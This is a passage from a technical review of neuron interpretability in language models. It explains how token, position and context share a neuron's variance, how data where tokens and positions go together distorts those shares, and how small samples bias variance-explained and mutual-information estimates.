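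The most common family was unigram neurons, each of which fires almost only on one word or word fragment. They are mostly in the first two layers. Some are alphabet neurons, which respond most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found these for 18 of the 26 letters. Position neurons somewhat surprised the researchers, because the position embedding could supply the same information directly. Unigram neurons are similarly puzzling, and the suggested explanation is that they give the model a larger, "extended" token embedding.

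After noticing one neuron that fires when the previous token contains a comma, the researchers shifted all their unigram labels by one place and ran the tests again. They found many more of these previous-token neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0). Grouping by the current token would have left these neurons' responses in the context remainder, as in the example with A and B. A large remainder is therefore a reason to try other labels, and does not show that a neuron is uninterpretable.

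The paper identifies the position neurons in layers 0 to 2 using mutual information rather than this formula, so it has no variance shares to compare with those of the unigram neurons. It plots some position neurons' average activation at each position, with a band showing the standard deviation. If a neuron's average varies across positions by much more than the width of the band, position explains most of its variance.

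### One word with four spellings

A yes/no label can make a neuron look far less selective than it is. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on all four spellings of a rare word and 0 on everything else, and each spelling fills one place in 10,000. The neuron fires at 4 places in 10,000, so its total variance is about 0.0004. A label for one spelling leaves no variance where it applies, because the activation there is always 1. The remaining places still include the other three spellings, so their variance is about 0.0003. The score is 1 − 0.0003/0.0004, or about 25%.

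The neuron responds to the word perfectly, but it scores 25% on each of the four single-spelling labels if the spellings are equally common. If their frequencies differ, its score on each label is close to that spelling's share of the firings. It would score 100% on a label covering all four spellings.

Gurnee and colleagues addressed part of this problem by splitting unigram neurons' activations by whether the letters form a whole word, begin a longer word or occur inside one. For "an", examples are "an", "anagram" and "gigantism". A single label for all three cases would hide differences between neurons that otherwise look like duplicates.

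The same problem is larger for neurons that respond to a grammatical category. A neuron that fires on every plural noun scores close to zero on the label for any one noun, yet knowing the exact token would explain most of its variance. Grouping by the full vocabulary avoids having to guess the right label, but it creates tens of thousands of groups, many with only a few members, and small groups inflate the token's share of the variance.

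### An early table from a translation model

*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) reported token and position shares side by side for LSTMs before GPT-2 existed. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running list of numbers, so it can track position without position embeddings. The paper's "neurons" are the 500 entries in the top layer's list, rather than the hidden units of an MLP. The models translated United Nations documents, and each was trained on about 500,000 sentences.

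For the highest-ranked neurons in an English–Spanish model, the paper gives the percentage of variance that disappears when one knows the word's position in the sentence, and the percentage that disappears when one knows the word. Four of them show the range:

| Neuron | Position | Token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 464 | 92% | 10% | 102% |
| 228 | 0.38% | 96% | 96% |
| 124 | 77% | 48% | 125% |
| 49 | 11% | 6.1% | 17% |

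Neuron 464 mainly tracks position, and neuron 228 mainly tracks the token. Neither explains much of neuron 49's variance, and the rest could come from interaction or context. Neuron 124 depends substantially on both, but its shares sum to 125%, and neuron 464's sum to 102%. Totals above 100% are impossible with balanced inputs, but real sentences are not balanced. The next section explains how that produces such totals.

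Bau and colleagues also compared the top ten neurons from two of their rankings. One ranking favoured neurons that had a good match to a single neuron in every other model, and position explained more than 60% of the variance in eight of its top ten. Another favoured neurons that could be predicted from all the neurons of another model combined, and the word explained more than 80% of the variance in seven of its top ten. They infer that information about the word is often spread over several neurons, while a few neurons are enough for position. This is only weak evidence about transformers, because the lists are short and come from one model.

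The paper's appendix includes a real example of interaction. One neuron responds strongly to numbers that open a sentence, as in a numbered list of paragraphs, but not to numbers later in a sentence or to other words at the start. The response is a large negative activation, so it would not have shown up in an on/off record. The researchers found this neuron by looking at its activations, and they point out that few people would have thought to test for this combination in advance.

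### Separating position from context without grouping by token

Balanced inputs are hard to get from real text, but using position and context as the factors, instead of token and position, still gives exact shares. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) split each hidden state into an overall mean, a position part, a context part and a remainder. The position part is the average hidden state at that position over all sequences, minus the overall mean. The context part is the average over all positions in one sequence, minus the overall mean. The same arithmetic works for a single neuron's activations.

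The parts are orthogonal, meaning that their cross products average to zero, because every sequence fills every position exactly once. Sequences and positions therefore form a complete grid, and the argument for balanced tokens applies unchanged. The argument holds however unevenly the tokens are distributed, since the token is not one of the factors. If the sequences differ in length, the grid has gaps and the argument fails.

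The drawback is that the remainder mixes the effect of the current token with the interaction between sequence and position. The two can't be separated because each combination of sequence and position occurs only once. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the remainder is not negligible and contains token-specific information. A neuron that responds only to "title" would have most of its variance in the remainder, and some in the context part if certain documents use the word often. The position part can also include token effects. If every text opens with "The", the average at position 1 includes the response to "The".

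Song and Zhong partly addressed this concern by running BLOOM, a large language model, on random tokens, which have no preferred positions. The position parts kept the same smooth, low-dimensional structure, so that structure doesn't depend on which words tend to open a text. But the position parts had abrupt jumps in a four-layer transformer they trained to add numbers. A neuron's position effect may therefore change sharply from one position to the next in a small model trained on an artificial task.

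They also report a separate finding, that the position and context parts are "nearly orthogonal". In GPT-2, the position and context vectors are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05. The network could have learned vectors that were not perpendicular, whereas the cross products average to zero by construction. A single neuron has only one dimension, so the finding about perpendicular vectors does not apply to it, but its variance still splits exactly.

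The position part is large in GPT-2 and small in some later models. Its size relative to the hidden states, averaged over layers, is 0.84 for GPT-2 on web text, 0.30 for BLOOM and 0.14 for Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding. These figures compare the spread of the position parts with that of the hidden states, each along the single direction in which it varies most. They are therefore not shares of variance, and a few extreme positions could produce a high value.

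*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to versions of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, including one without position encoding. Only about the first four positions had distinct averages after the first layer, but all positions did by the seventh. This agrees with the probing results of Haviv and colleagues. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) makes a similar split for models that process images, but with only a mean, a position part and a "content" part that combines everything else.

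### Variance shares when a model infers its task

Similar ratios appear in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026), which studies how small transformers infer a task from their input. Yan, Yang and Zhong trained six-layer models on artificial sequences with a vocabulary of six tokens. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of rolls of one of three biased dice. In another, each sequence came from one of three Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend on the current one. The model had to infer which die or chain had generated the sequence.

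They examined the hidden state at the last position, so position did not vary, and used the task and the current token as the two factors. Because a biased die shows some faces more often than others, they gave all 18 combinations of task and token equal weight. With 1,024 sequences per task, each combination had about 170 examples on average, far more than most tokens have in a vocabulary of 50,000.

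Task and token together explained at least 97.5% of the variance in every layer for the dice and 92.9% for the Markov chains. The interaction between them accounted for at most 1.3% of the explained variance for the dice. For the Markov chains, it rose from under 0.1% in the first layer to 51% in the last.

The tasks may explain this difference. The next roll of a die depends only on which die it is, so the model doesn't need to combine the task with the current token, whereas the next token in a Markov chain depends on both together. Yan and colleagues found that adding the model's output scores as a third factor accounted for essentially all of the late interaction. They conclude that it is part of computing the prediction rather than a genuine interaction between task and token. This is debatable, because the correct prediction also depends jointly on task and token. Adding the output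 scores explains the interaction's purpose, but the hidden state still depends on the two factors in combination.

The output scores overlap with the other two factors, so the three shares no longer add up. In such cases, the paper reports both the share of variance each factor explains alone and the share it explains of the variance left over by the other factors. By the second measure, the task label explained about 70% in the middle layers and about 42% in the last. The label's apparent importance therefore depends on the layer and on which other factors the analysis includes.

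Context can also account for almost all of a neuron's variance, even in a small model. In another experiment, the sequences contained brackets that had to match over long distances. Where the model had to make these matches, the task and the last three bracket characters explained almost none of the variance.

Natural language falls between these extremes. In *Everyone Was Right* (2026), the word itself accounts for 19% to 38% of the variance in language models' representations of words. Its grammatical class accounts for 1% to 3%, the interaction between word and class for 2% to 8%, and the particular context for the remaining 56% to 72%. Individual neurons can be far more selective than these whole representations, but the figures suggest that a neuron with a token share of 90% is unusual in a language model, though it might be typical in a model trained on dice rolls.

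## When tokens and positions occur together in the data

The shares of variance for token and position add up properly only if each token is equally common at every position. Ordinary text violates this condition starting with the first word, and many artificial tasks violate it too. A neuron that depends only on position can then appear to depend on the token as well, and collecting more of the same data will not correct the error.

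### A position neuron that looks like a token neuron

For example, a dataset might contain 100 two-token inputs, 90 in the order AB and 10 in the order BA. Position 1 then holds token A in 90% of inputs and token B in the other 10%. A neuron outputs 1 at position 1 and 0 at position 2, whatever the tokens are.

| Place | Number of places | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A at position 1 | 90 | 1 |
| B at position 1 | 10 | 1 |
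| A at position 2 | 10 | 0 |
| B at position 2 | 90 | 0 |

Half of the activations are 1, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The activation never varies within a position, so position explains 100% of the variance. Of the 100 places with token A, 90 have an activation of 1 and 10 have an activation of 0, so their variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The places with token B have the same variance. The token therefore appears to explain 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 64% of the total variance.

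The neuron does not respond to the token. The 64% arises because knowing the token is enough to guess the position correctly nine times out of ten.

Comparing each share with what token and position explain together (here 100%) shows where the 64% belongs:

- Unique to position: 100% − 64% (token alone) = 36%
- Unique to token: 100% − 100% (position alone) = 0%
- Shared: 100% + 64% − 100% (both together) = 64%

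For a neuron that outputs 1 on A and 0 on B, the unique shares are swapped in the same data, with 36% unique to the token, 0% unique to position and 64% shared. The shared part is the same for both neurons, so only the unique parts distinguish them.

With 50 inputs of each order, half the activations within each token are ones and half are zeros. Their variance is 0.25, the same as the total variance, so the token's share of the variance falls to zero. If A fills position 1 in a fraction p of these inputs, the token appears to explain (2p − 1)² of the variance, which is 4% when p is 60% and 96% when p is 99%.

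The five-part formula from the previous section also gives wrong results on unbalanced data. In the 90/10 data, the mean is 0.5, the effect of A is +0.4 and the effect of position 1 is +0.5. These add up to 1.4 for A at position 1, but the actual activation is 1, so the remaining −0.4 goes into the interaction term. Over all four combinations, this false interaction accounts for another 64% of the variance.

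Overlap can hide a response as well as create one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1, plus 1 if the token is A, minus 1 if the position is 1. In the 90/10 data, the two effects cancel at the 180 common places, so the activation there is always 1. Token and position each explain 10% of the variance alone, but together they explain all of it. The shared part is therefore 10% + 10% − 100% = −80%, which statisticians call suppression. With balanced inputs, token and position would each explain 50%.

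### How a total can reach 125%

The same arithmetic applies to the table by Bau and colleagues, where position explains 77% of the variance of neuron 124 and the token explains 48%. These figures add up to 125% because the sum counts the variance they share twice. Token and position together cannot explain more than 100%, so at least 25% of the variance must be shared.

The table does not give the share of variance that token and position explain together, but it must lie between 77% (what position explains alone) and 100%. The part unique to position is therefore between 29% and 52%, and the part unique to the token is between 0% and 23%. Neuron 464, at 92% for position and 10% for the token, is a much clearer case, because at least 82% of its variance is unique to position.

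Tokens and positions may overlap partly because many paragraphs in United Nations documents open with the same few verbs. Bau and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and "recalls". In these documents, such a neuron might partly be responding to the start of a paragraph. Rare words may also contribute, since a word that occurs only once in the test data predicts its position perfectly.

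### The token that always comes first

Many language models receive a special start token before the text. This token appears only at position 1, and no other token appears there, so the token and the position overlap completely.

The start token also produces some of the largest values in the network. *the curious case of the bos token*, a blog post, plots hidden states in GPT-2 small and two larger models and finds "massive activations" on the start token. At later positions, the hidden state's values are typically about a hundredth of that size. The massive activations are entries in the hidden state, not MLP neurons, but a neuron with the same pattern would badly distort the variance shares. Suppose its activation is 100 on the start token and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 over the other 1,023 positions. Because of the start token alone, token and position would each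 explain about 91% of the variance.

Other researchers have removed or moved the start token to learn whether the token or the position is responsible, and the answer depends on the model. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put nearly every token in the vocabulary at the first position of seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. In these models, the first position is therefore enough to make nearly any token produce massive activations. Sun and colleagues explain that the first token can attend only to itself, which makes attention at that position the same linear map for every text.

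In other models, the token matters. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) ran three Gemma models with and without the start token and found massive activations only when it was present. Without it, another token stood at position 1, so the position alone was not enough. *House of Cards* (2024) moved the start token to the middle or end of the input in Mistral 7B, and the massive activations moved with it. In Llama 3, the start token also has massive activations at any position. According to Sun and colleagues, almost any other token triggers them at the first position in Llama 3 8B, so either the start token or the first position is enough in that model.

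All of these models are far larger than GPT-2 small, but they show why researchers should test a neuron's response to the start of a text before labeling it as a response to the token or to the position. On ordinary inputs, the start token always comes first, so the two kinds of response would look the same.

Leaving the start token out of the counts, as Voita and colleagues did, is safer than leaving it out of the input. When the input has no start token, an ordinary token comes first and, in many models, has the extreme activations instead. The Gemma models also predicted text less well without the start token.

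### Stock openings, templates and full stops

For ordinary words, the overlap between token and position is rarely complete but can still be large. *TinyStories* (2023) introduced a set of synthetic children's stories for training very small language models. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) counted four-word phrases in a tenth of that dataset and found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories, "there was a little" in 28% and "a little girl named" in 17%.

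Suppose "Once" opens 59% of stories and appears nowhere else. A neuron that fires at the first word of every story would score about 59% on the label "Once", even though it responds only to position. A neuron that detects "Once" would have about 59% of its variance explained by position.

*TinyStories* also describes a neuron that is hard to label for this reason. Judging by the tokens that activate it most, it seems to mark the first appearance of a story's protagonist. In a story that begins "Once upon a time there was a little girl named Lily", the name is the eleventh word and directly follows "named", so a list of top tokens cannot show whether the neuron responds to the character's role, the word "named" or an early position.

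A more varied dataset reduces this problem. For their SimpleStories dataset, Finke and colleagues specified the first letter and part of speech of each story's first word. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", occurs in only 7.5% of the stories. They also compared one-layer models trained on SimpleStories and TinyStories. In the TinyStories model, the strongest direct link from one token to the next was from the start token to "once", so the stock opening had affected the model's weights.

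Templates that researchers write themselves can tie tokens to positions even more closely. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for features of Llama 3 8B that respond to parts of speech. They tested the features on short template sentences, many of which begin with "I", as in "I see the dog". Some features fired on the opening word, which confused the results. When the researchers put a word of a different part of speech in front of each sentence, these activations all moved to the new first word. The features were responding to the first position in the input, and without this check some would have been mistaken for pronoun features.

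Artificial tasks often have a fixed format. If every input looks like "23+45=", the plus sign is always at position 3 and the equals sign always at position 6. A neuron that fires only at position 3 may respond to the plus sign, the position or both. Digits are easier to separate from positions, because a 7 can occur at positions 1, 2, 4 and 5. The abrupt jumps that Song and Zhong found between neighbouring positions in an addition model could also be due to a symbol, if the same symbol always appears where the jump occurs.

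Full stops are also tied to position, but to position counted from the end of the sentence. Suppose the inputs are single sentences with lengths spread evenly from 10 to 30 tokens, and a neuron fires only on the final full stop. Position counted from the start explains 13% of the neuron's variance, while position counted from the end explains 100%. Activations in a causal model don't depend on later tokens, so the neuron must be responding to the full stop itself or the words before it, rather than to the distance from the end.

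Full stops may also share a mechanism with the start of the text. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can produce massive activations because, in early layers, these tokens attend mostly to themselves, as the first token must. *House of Cards* found massive activations in Mistral 7B on the first full stop or line break when the input had no start token. Adding a start token removed them from that token. A neuron that picked up this signal would look like a "first full stop" neuron in one study and not in another, depending on whether the researchers added a start token.

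### Neighbouring tokens and token frequency

Some tokens also tend to occur together. In TinyStories, "upon" is usually at position 2, after "Once", so a neuron that fires there could be responding to the current token, the previous token or the position. Gurnee and colleagues looked for previous-token neurons by shifting their labels one place, but a high score on a shifted label is convincing evidence of such a neuron only if the neuron scores much lower on the unshifted labels.

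The overlap is usually small outside fixed phrases. Suppose commas fill 5% of places, "and" fills 3%, and one comma in five comes directly before "and". A neuron that fires after every comma scores 100% on the label "previous token is a comma" but only about 5% on the label "and".

Tokens also occur together with topics, though more loosely. Gurnee and colleagues show a neuron that fires in medical text, such as research abstracts, and not in other text. Words like "patients" occur mostly in medical text, so their labels would score above zero even if the neuron responded only to the topic.

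Token frequency can change the shares of variance explained by token and position, even when the two are independent. Suppose a neuron's activation starts at 0 and increases by 1 for token A and by 1 at the first of two positions. If A makes up half of the tokens, token and position each explain 50% of the variance. If A makes up only 1%, token explains about 4% and position about 96%. The neuron is the same in both cases, so a report of its shares should include the token frequencies.

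A neuron can also respond to how often a token appeared in training. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the few tokens that did not trigger massive activations were mostly characters from scripts that were rare in training, and their embeddings had hardly changed from their random starting values. A neuron that fired on these tokens might look like a detector of a particular script when it was responding to their rarity.

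### Separating a word from its meaning

A token also has a meaning, and a neuron might respond to either. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, tested which matters more. A neuron that fires for both a lender and a riverside may simply be responding to the word "bank", which can mean either, though researchers often treat such a neuron as a sign that the network uses it to represent two unrelated concepts.

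Ait Hou and Hwa used a 2×2 design that compares pairs of sentences:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as lender, twice | "bank" as lender and as riverside |
| **Different word** | "bank" and a synonym | Two unrelated words |

They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a text collection in which people had marked the meaning of each word. For each pair, they compared the activations of all the MLP neurons in a layer at the target word. They did this in nine models, ranging from GPT-2 small and the 110-million-parameter BERT and ELECTRA to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

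In every model, two uses of the same word with different meanings had more similar activations than two synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a lexical contribution ratio:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − unrelated words)

Each entry is the average similarity for that kind of pair. R is above zero if the word contributes more than the meaning, and it is 1 if the word contributes everything. If the contributions of word and meaning add together, the word's share of the total is (1 + R)/2, not R. In GPT-2 small, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to about 65%.

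These figures probably overstate the role of the word, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. Any difference in meaning lowers the similarity for "different word, same meaning" and raises R.

Several controls support the basic result. The interaction between word and meaning was below 0.04 in every model, so adding the two contributions is reasonable. R correlated only weakly with word frequency (0.15) and not significantly with position. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym in the collection, but the effect of changing a word's meaning did not differ significantly between those words and the rest. The main result also held for 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, but R for GPT-2 small ran from 0.98 to 0.57 there, much higher than in SemCor. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the data.

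Another control weakens Ait Hou and Hwa's claim that the effect is not merely inherited from the token embeddings. They computed R from the embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, and got 0.71 for GPT-2 small. The first layer's 0.74 is barely higher, and every later layer is lower. In BERT and ELECTRA, even the first layer is lower. These figures fit a simpler account at least as well, in which the neurons inherit information about the word from the embedding and the context gradually adds the meaning.

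They then tested whether the distinction affects the model's predictions. For each of 53 words, they picked neurons whose activations differed strongly between two meanings, A and B, and "sense-blind" neurons whose activations hardly differed. They replaced each group's activations with their averages, 142 neurons at a time, and measured the change in perplexity in GPT-2 small:

| Neurons replaced | Sentences with meaning A | Sentences with meaning B |
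|---|---|---|
| Selective for A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing neurons selective for B clearly hurt predictions for B and barely changed those for A. The result for A is much less certain because its increase of 0.55 is smaller than the 0.64 decrease from replacing random neurons. A separate test gave clearer support. The model's accuracy at telling the meanings apart fell by 8 percentage points without the selective neurons and by less than 1 point without the sense-blind ones.

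A neuron that responds only to position would have similar activations for both meanings of "bank", so being sense-blind does not make a neuron a word detector. Ait Hou and Hwa say that one extracted feature, which is sense-blind for 232 different words, encodes word form, but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs and so is hardly selective for any word. Their separate search for neurons that fire reliably on one word and differently on others is better evidence. About 67% of those neurons were sense-blind, and only 0.1% were selective for a meaning.

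### One neuron on three datasets

Correlations between tokens, positions and topics vary between datasets, so a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration of this problem. The "neurons" in that paper are entries in BERT's final hidden state at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, not MLP neurons.

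The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a business card. Each list alone would have suggested a clear label.

The researchers repeated this with 25 randomly chosen neurons and four datasets. Two annotators looked at each neuron's ten top sentences in one dataset. Both saw a pattern for 20 of the 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Across all four datasets, though, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions in the hidden state also produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is poor evidence that the neuron has a special role.

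Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of the hidden-state space, similar sentences lie close together within each region, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The top ten sentences in one dataset may also activate the neuron far less than those in another. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of pairwise comparisons between datasets. Ranking the sentences from all the datasets in a single list would therefore expose some false labels.

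Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets. This test is strict, and a real association could fail it by chance in one dataset, so the drop overstates how much the associations depend on the dataset. Even so, an association between a neuron and a token in one dataset is weak evidence about other text.

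Using several datasets helps only if the misleading correlation differs between them. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses this concern by noting that each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. This rules out a label that fits only one source, but not a correlation that the sources share. Voita and colleagues compare Wikipedia, mathematics and code, which is a good check for correlations between ordinary tokens and positions, but it cannot separate the start token from position 1 if every text begins with that token.

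### Separating token and position in existing data

Researchers can often separate the two without running new inputs, as long as the data contain some exceptions to the usual pattern.

The simplest method is to hold one property fixed, which statisticians call stratifying. In the 90/10 example, among the places with A, the activation is 1 at position 1 and 0 at position 2, so position matters. Shuffling activations within a token tests whether such a difference is significant. At position 1, the activation is 1 for both A and B, so the token doesn't matter there. The design by Ait Hou and Hwa similarly holds the word fixed while the meaning changes.

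A result for one token may not apply to others, so the comparison should cover several. Finding enough examples can also be difficult, because GPT-2 normally uses a token without a leading space for the first word of a text and a different token, with the space, for the same word later in a paragraph. The token at position 1 may be rare at later positions, except after line breaks or quotation marks. Treating the two versions as one token provides more examples, but the comparison no longer holds the token fixed.

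Another method is to report the unique and shared parts alongside the separate shares. The unique part includes only the variance that the other property cannot explain, so it can understate a property's importance. For example, if A fills position 1 in 99% of inputs, only 4% of the position neuron's variance is unique to position, even though position alone determines the activation.

Reweighting goes further and estimates what the shares would be if tokens and positions were unrelated. Each place receives the weight

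P(token) × P(position) / P(token and position together)

where P is the fraction of places. In the 90/10 data, A at position 1 fills 45% of places and would fill 25% if token and position were unrelated, so its weight is 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. A at position 2 fills 5% of places, so its weight is 0.25/0.05 = 5. With these weights, the token's share falls to 0% and position keeps its 100%. The overall frequencies of tokens and positions stay the same. Yan and colleagues did something similar when they gave every combination of task and token equal weight.

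The drawback is that the result then depends heavily on the exceptions. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For 100 inputs of two tokens, it gives:

| A at position 1 | Apparent token share | Unique to position | Effective number of places (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 200 |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 150 |
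| 90% | 64% | 36% | 72 |
| 99% | 96% | 4% | 8 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | Undefined |

Texts in which a token appears at an unusual position may also be unusual in other ways. For instance, a text that opens with "upon" may be a fragment cut from the middle of a sentence. If the neuron responds to fragments, reweighting will magnify that response and make it look like an effect of the token or the position. Stratifying has the same weakness, because texts with the same token at the same position can still differ in context.

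### When the two never separate

The case in the last row of the table has no solution. If A is always at position 1 and B is always at position 2, a neuron that detects A and a neuron that detects position 1 have the same activations throughout the data. Any measure calculated from those activations must give both neurons the same result, however much data there is. Stratifying fails because A never appears at a second position, and reweighting fails because it requires dividing by zero for the missing combinations.

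The problem can affect only part of a dataset. In the arithmetic inputs, the activations can show whether a neuron distinguishes a 7 from a 3 at the same position, but not whether it responds to the plus sign or to position 3. A regression program may still print separate figures for the plus sign and the position, but these come from assumptions built into the program, such as that position's effect changes smoothly. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to examine the weights or run inputs that the original data lack, as *House of Cards* did by moving the start token to the middle of the text.

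## Errors from small samples, rare tokens and repeated contexts

Small samples can make a neuron seem to respond to tokens or positions when it responds to neither. Its average activation will differ a little from one token or position to the next by chance, and variance explained and mutual information both include these differences. Neither measure can fall below zero, so the errors raise the estimates instead of cancelling out. More data usually reduces this error, but it cannot separate a token from a position that always accompanies it.

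### Variance explained by chance

A rare token can appear to explain a neuron's activation even when the activation varies with the context and has nothing to do with the current token. If a token occurs once in the data, the average activation for that token is its only activation, so the variance around the average is zero and the token appears to explain the activation completely. If a token occurs twice, the variance around the average is typically half of the neuron's variance. With four occurrences, it is typically three quarters.

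Each token type therefore removes one observation's worth of variance, however often it occurs. For k token types and N observations, the share explained by chance averages

(k − 1)/(N − 1)

With 500 token types in 2,000 observations, this is 499/1,999, or about 25%. The result holds for any distribution of activations, as long as they are unrelated to the tokens and to each other. If the activations are also normally distributed, η² has a beta distribution, as MathWorld's *Correlation Ratio* notes. Its standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points, so nearly all unresponsive neurons would score between 22% and 28%.

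Position explains much less by chance than tokens do. With S sequences of equal length, the chance share for position is about 1/S, regardless of length. A dataset of 100 sequences of 64 tokens has 6,400 places, and each position occurs 100 times, so position explains about 1% by chance. If those places contain 2,000 different tokens, each token occurs only about three times on average, and tokens explain 31% by chance. A neuron that responds to neither would therefore look like a moderately good token neuron but not like a position neuron.

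Doubling the number of sequences halves the chance share for position, because the number of positions stays the same. The chance share for tokens falls more slowly, because new text adds new rare tokens.

Among the top-ranked individual neurons in Bau and colleagues' table for their English–Spanish model, the lowest position share is 0.14%, but the lowest token share is 6.1%. Chance would produce a pattern like this, and Bau and colleagues describe no correction for this error. Part of the 6.1% may be a real response to tokens or overlap with position, so it does not measure the error. Still, a token share of 6% or 7% in that table is little evidence that a neuron responds to tokens.

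Estimates of the interaction between token and position have the largest errors. If the 6,400 places contain 5,000 different pairs of token and position, the pairs explain 78% of the variance by chance in a neuron that responds only to context. This leaves 22% attributed to context, when the correct figure is 100%.

### Mutual information by chance

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem, because an experiment can show an animal each stimulus only a limited number of times. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, derive a formula for the average error and trace its main term to a 1955 paper by Miller. In nats, for k stimuli, R possible responses and N observations, the error is about

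(k − 1)(R − 1)/(2N)

For an on/off neuron and T positions, this becomes (T − 1)/(2N). Ten sequences of 2,048 tokens give 2,047/40,960, or about 0.05 nats, which is the cut-off for positional neurons. The formula is an approximation. The exact average for a neuron that fires at random half the time is 0.053 nats, so such a neuron would typically be misclassified as positional.

This error does not meaningfully affect the OPT results. Voita and colleagues used over 5 million tokens in total, and even a million would reduce the error to 0.001 nats. The error could matter if their cut-off were applied to a much smaller sample.

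In *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) explain that the formula holds only when every possible response occurs many times for each stimulus. They also warn that averaging over many similar neurons does not remove the error, because it shifts every neuron's estimate in the same direction. In one of their simulations, the error became negligible once each stimulus had 32 times as many trials as there were possible responses, which would mean 64 sequences for an on/off neuron. The remaining error can still matter when the effect is small. With 64 sequences, a neuron firing at random half the time scores 0.008 nats, about twice the 0.0042 nats of a neuron that fires only at position 1 of 2,048.

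Recording more levels of activation increases the error. With 100 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the error is about 0.005 nats for an on/off record and 0.045 nats for a record with ten levels. A researcher who compared the raw values might conclude that the strength of firing carries information about position when it carries none. Ince and colleagues describe the same problem in neuroscience, where the exact timing of a neuron's spikes can appear to matter simply because there are more possible timings than spike counts.

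Dividing by the neuron's entropy makes the error look larger for neurons that rarely fire. In the ten-sequence example, a neuron that fires at random 1% of the time scores only 0.024 nats, but that is 43% of its entropy, compared with 8% for the neuron that fires half the time.

Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, found a similar effect in place cells, neurons in the mouse hippocampus that respond to the animal's location. These cells were active in under 1% of the time bins recorded while the mice were running. A rarely active cell with no significant tuning to place could score higher on information per spike than a more active cell that was clearly tuned.

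### Correcting variance explained

Epsilon-squared removes the chance share using only the counts of groups and observations:

ε² = 1 − (1 − η²)(N − 1)/(N − k)

Suppose η² is 40% in the example with 500 token types and 2,000 observations. Then ε² is 1 − 0.6 × 1,999/1,500, or 20%. Subtracting the chance share of 25% from η² would give 15%, which is too low because the 25% applies only to the variance that tokens don't really explain. For grouped data, ε² is the same as the adjusted R² of a regression, as *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* points out.

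Omega-squared is slightly lower:

ω² = [η² − (k − 1)q]/(1 + q), where q = (1 − η²)/(N − k)

In this example, the two differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends using either of them in place of η². *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* is less strict about this because the correction is typically small. That is reasonable for a psychology experiment with three or four groups, but not for a vocabulary, where the correction can be larger than the effect.

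Both measures can be negative. *Bias Correction for Eta Squared in One-Way ANOVA* (Liu, 2022) shows that ε² falls below zero whenever η² is below (k − 1)/(N − 1), which will happen for about half of unresponsive neurons. Researchers should keep the negative values when averaging over neurons, because replacing them with zeros would bring back the upward error.

The correction also fails if every token occurs only once, because k then equals N and computing ε² requires dividing by zero. Even when some tokens repeat, those that occur once contribute nothing to the estimate of how much the activation varies across occurrences of the same token, so ε² will be too high if the neuron's activation varies more on rare tokens than on common ones.

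Liu prefers bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, measures how much η² rises in them, and subtracts that rise from the original value. It worked well in Liu's simulations, which used four groups of 5 to 30 observations, but it works less well for rare tokens. With four occurrences per token, it would reduce the share of variance that tokens appear to explain by chance from 25% to about 6%. If every token occurs once, η² is 100% in the data and in every new sample, so the correction is zero.

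### Correcting mutual information

The Miller–Madow correction subtracts (k − 1)/(2N) from the raw information of an on/off neuron. Another method is to shuffle the activations among the places, compute the information again, and subtract the average over many shuffles. Both have weaknesses, even in the simple case of ten sequences of 2,048 tokens (average values in nats):

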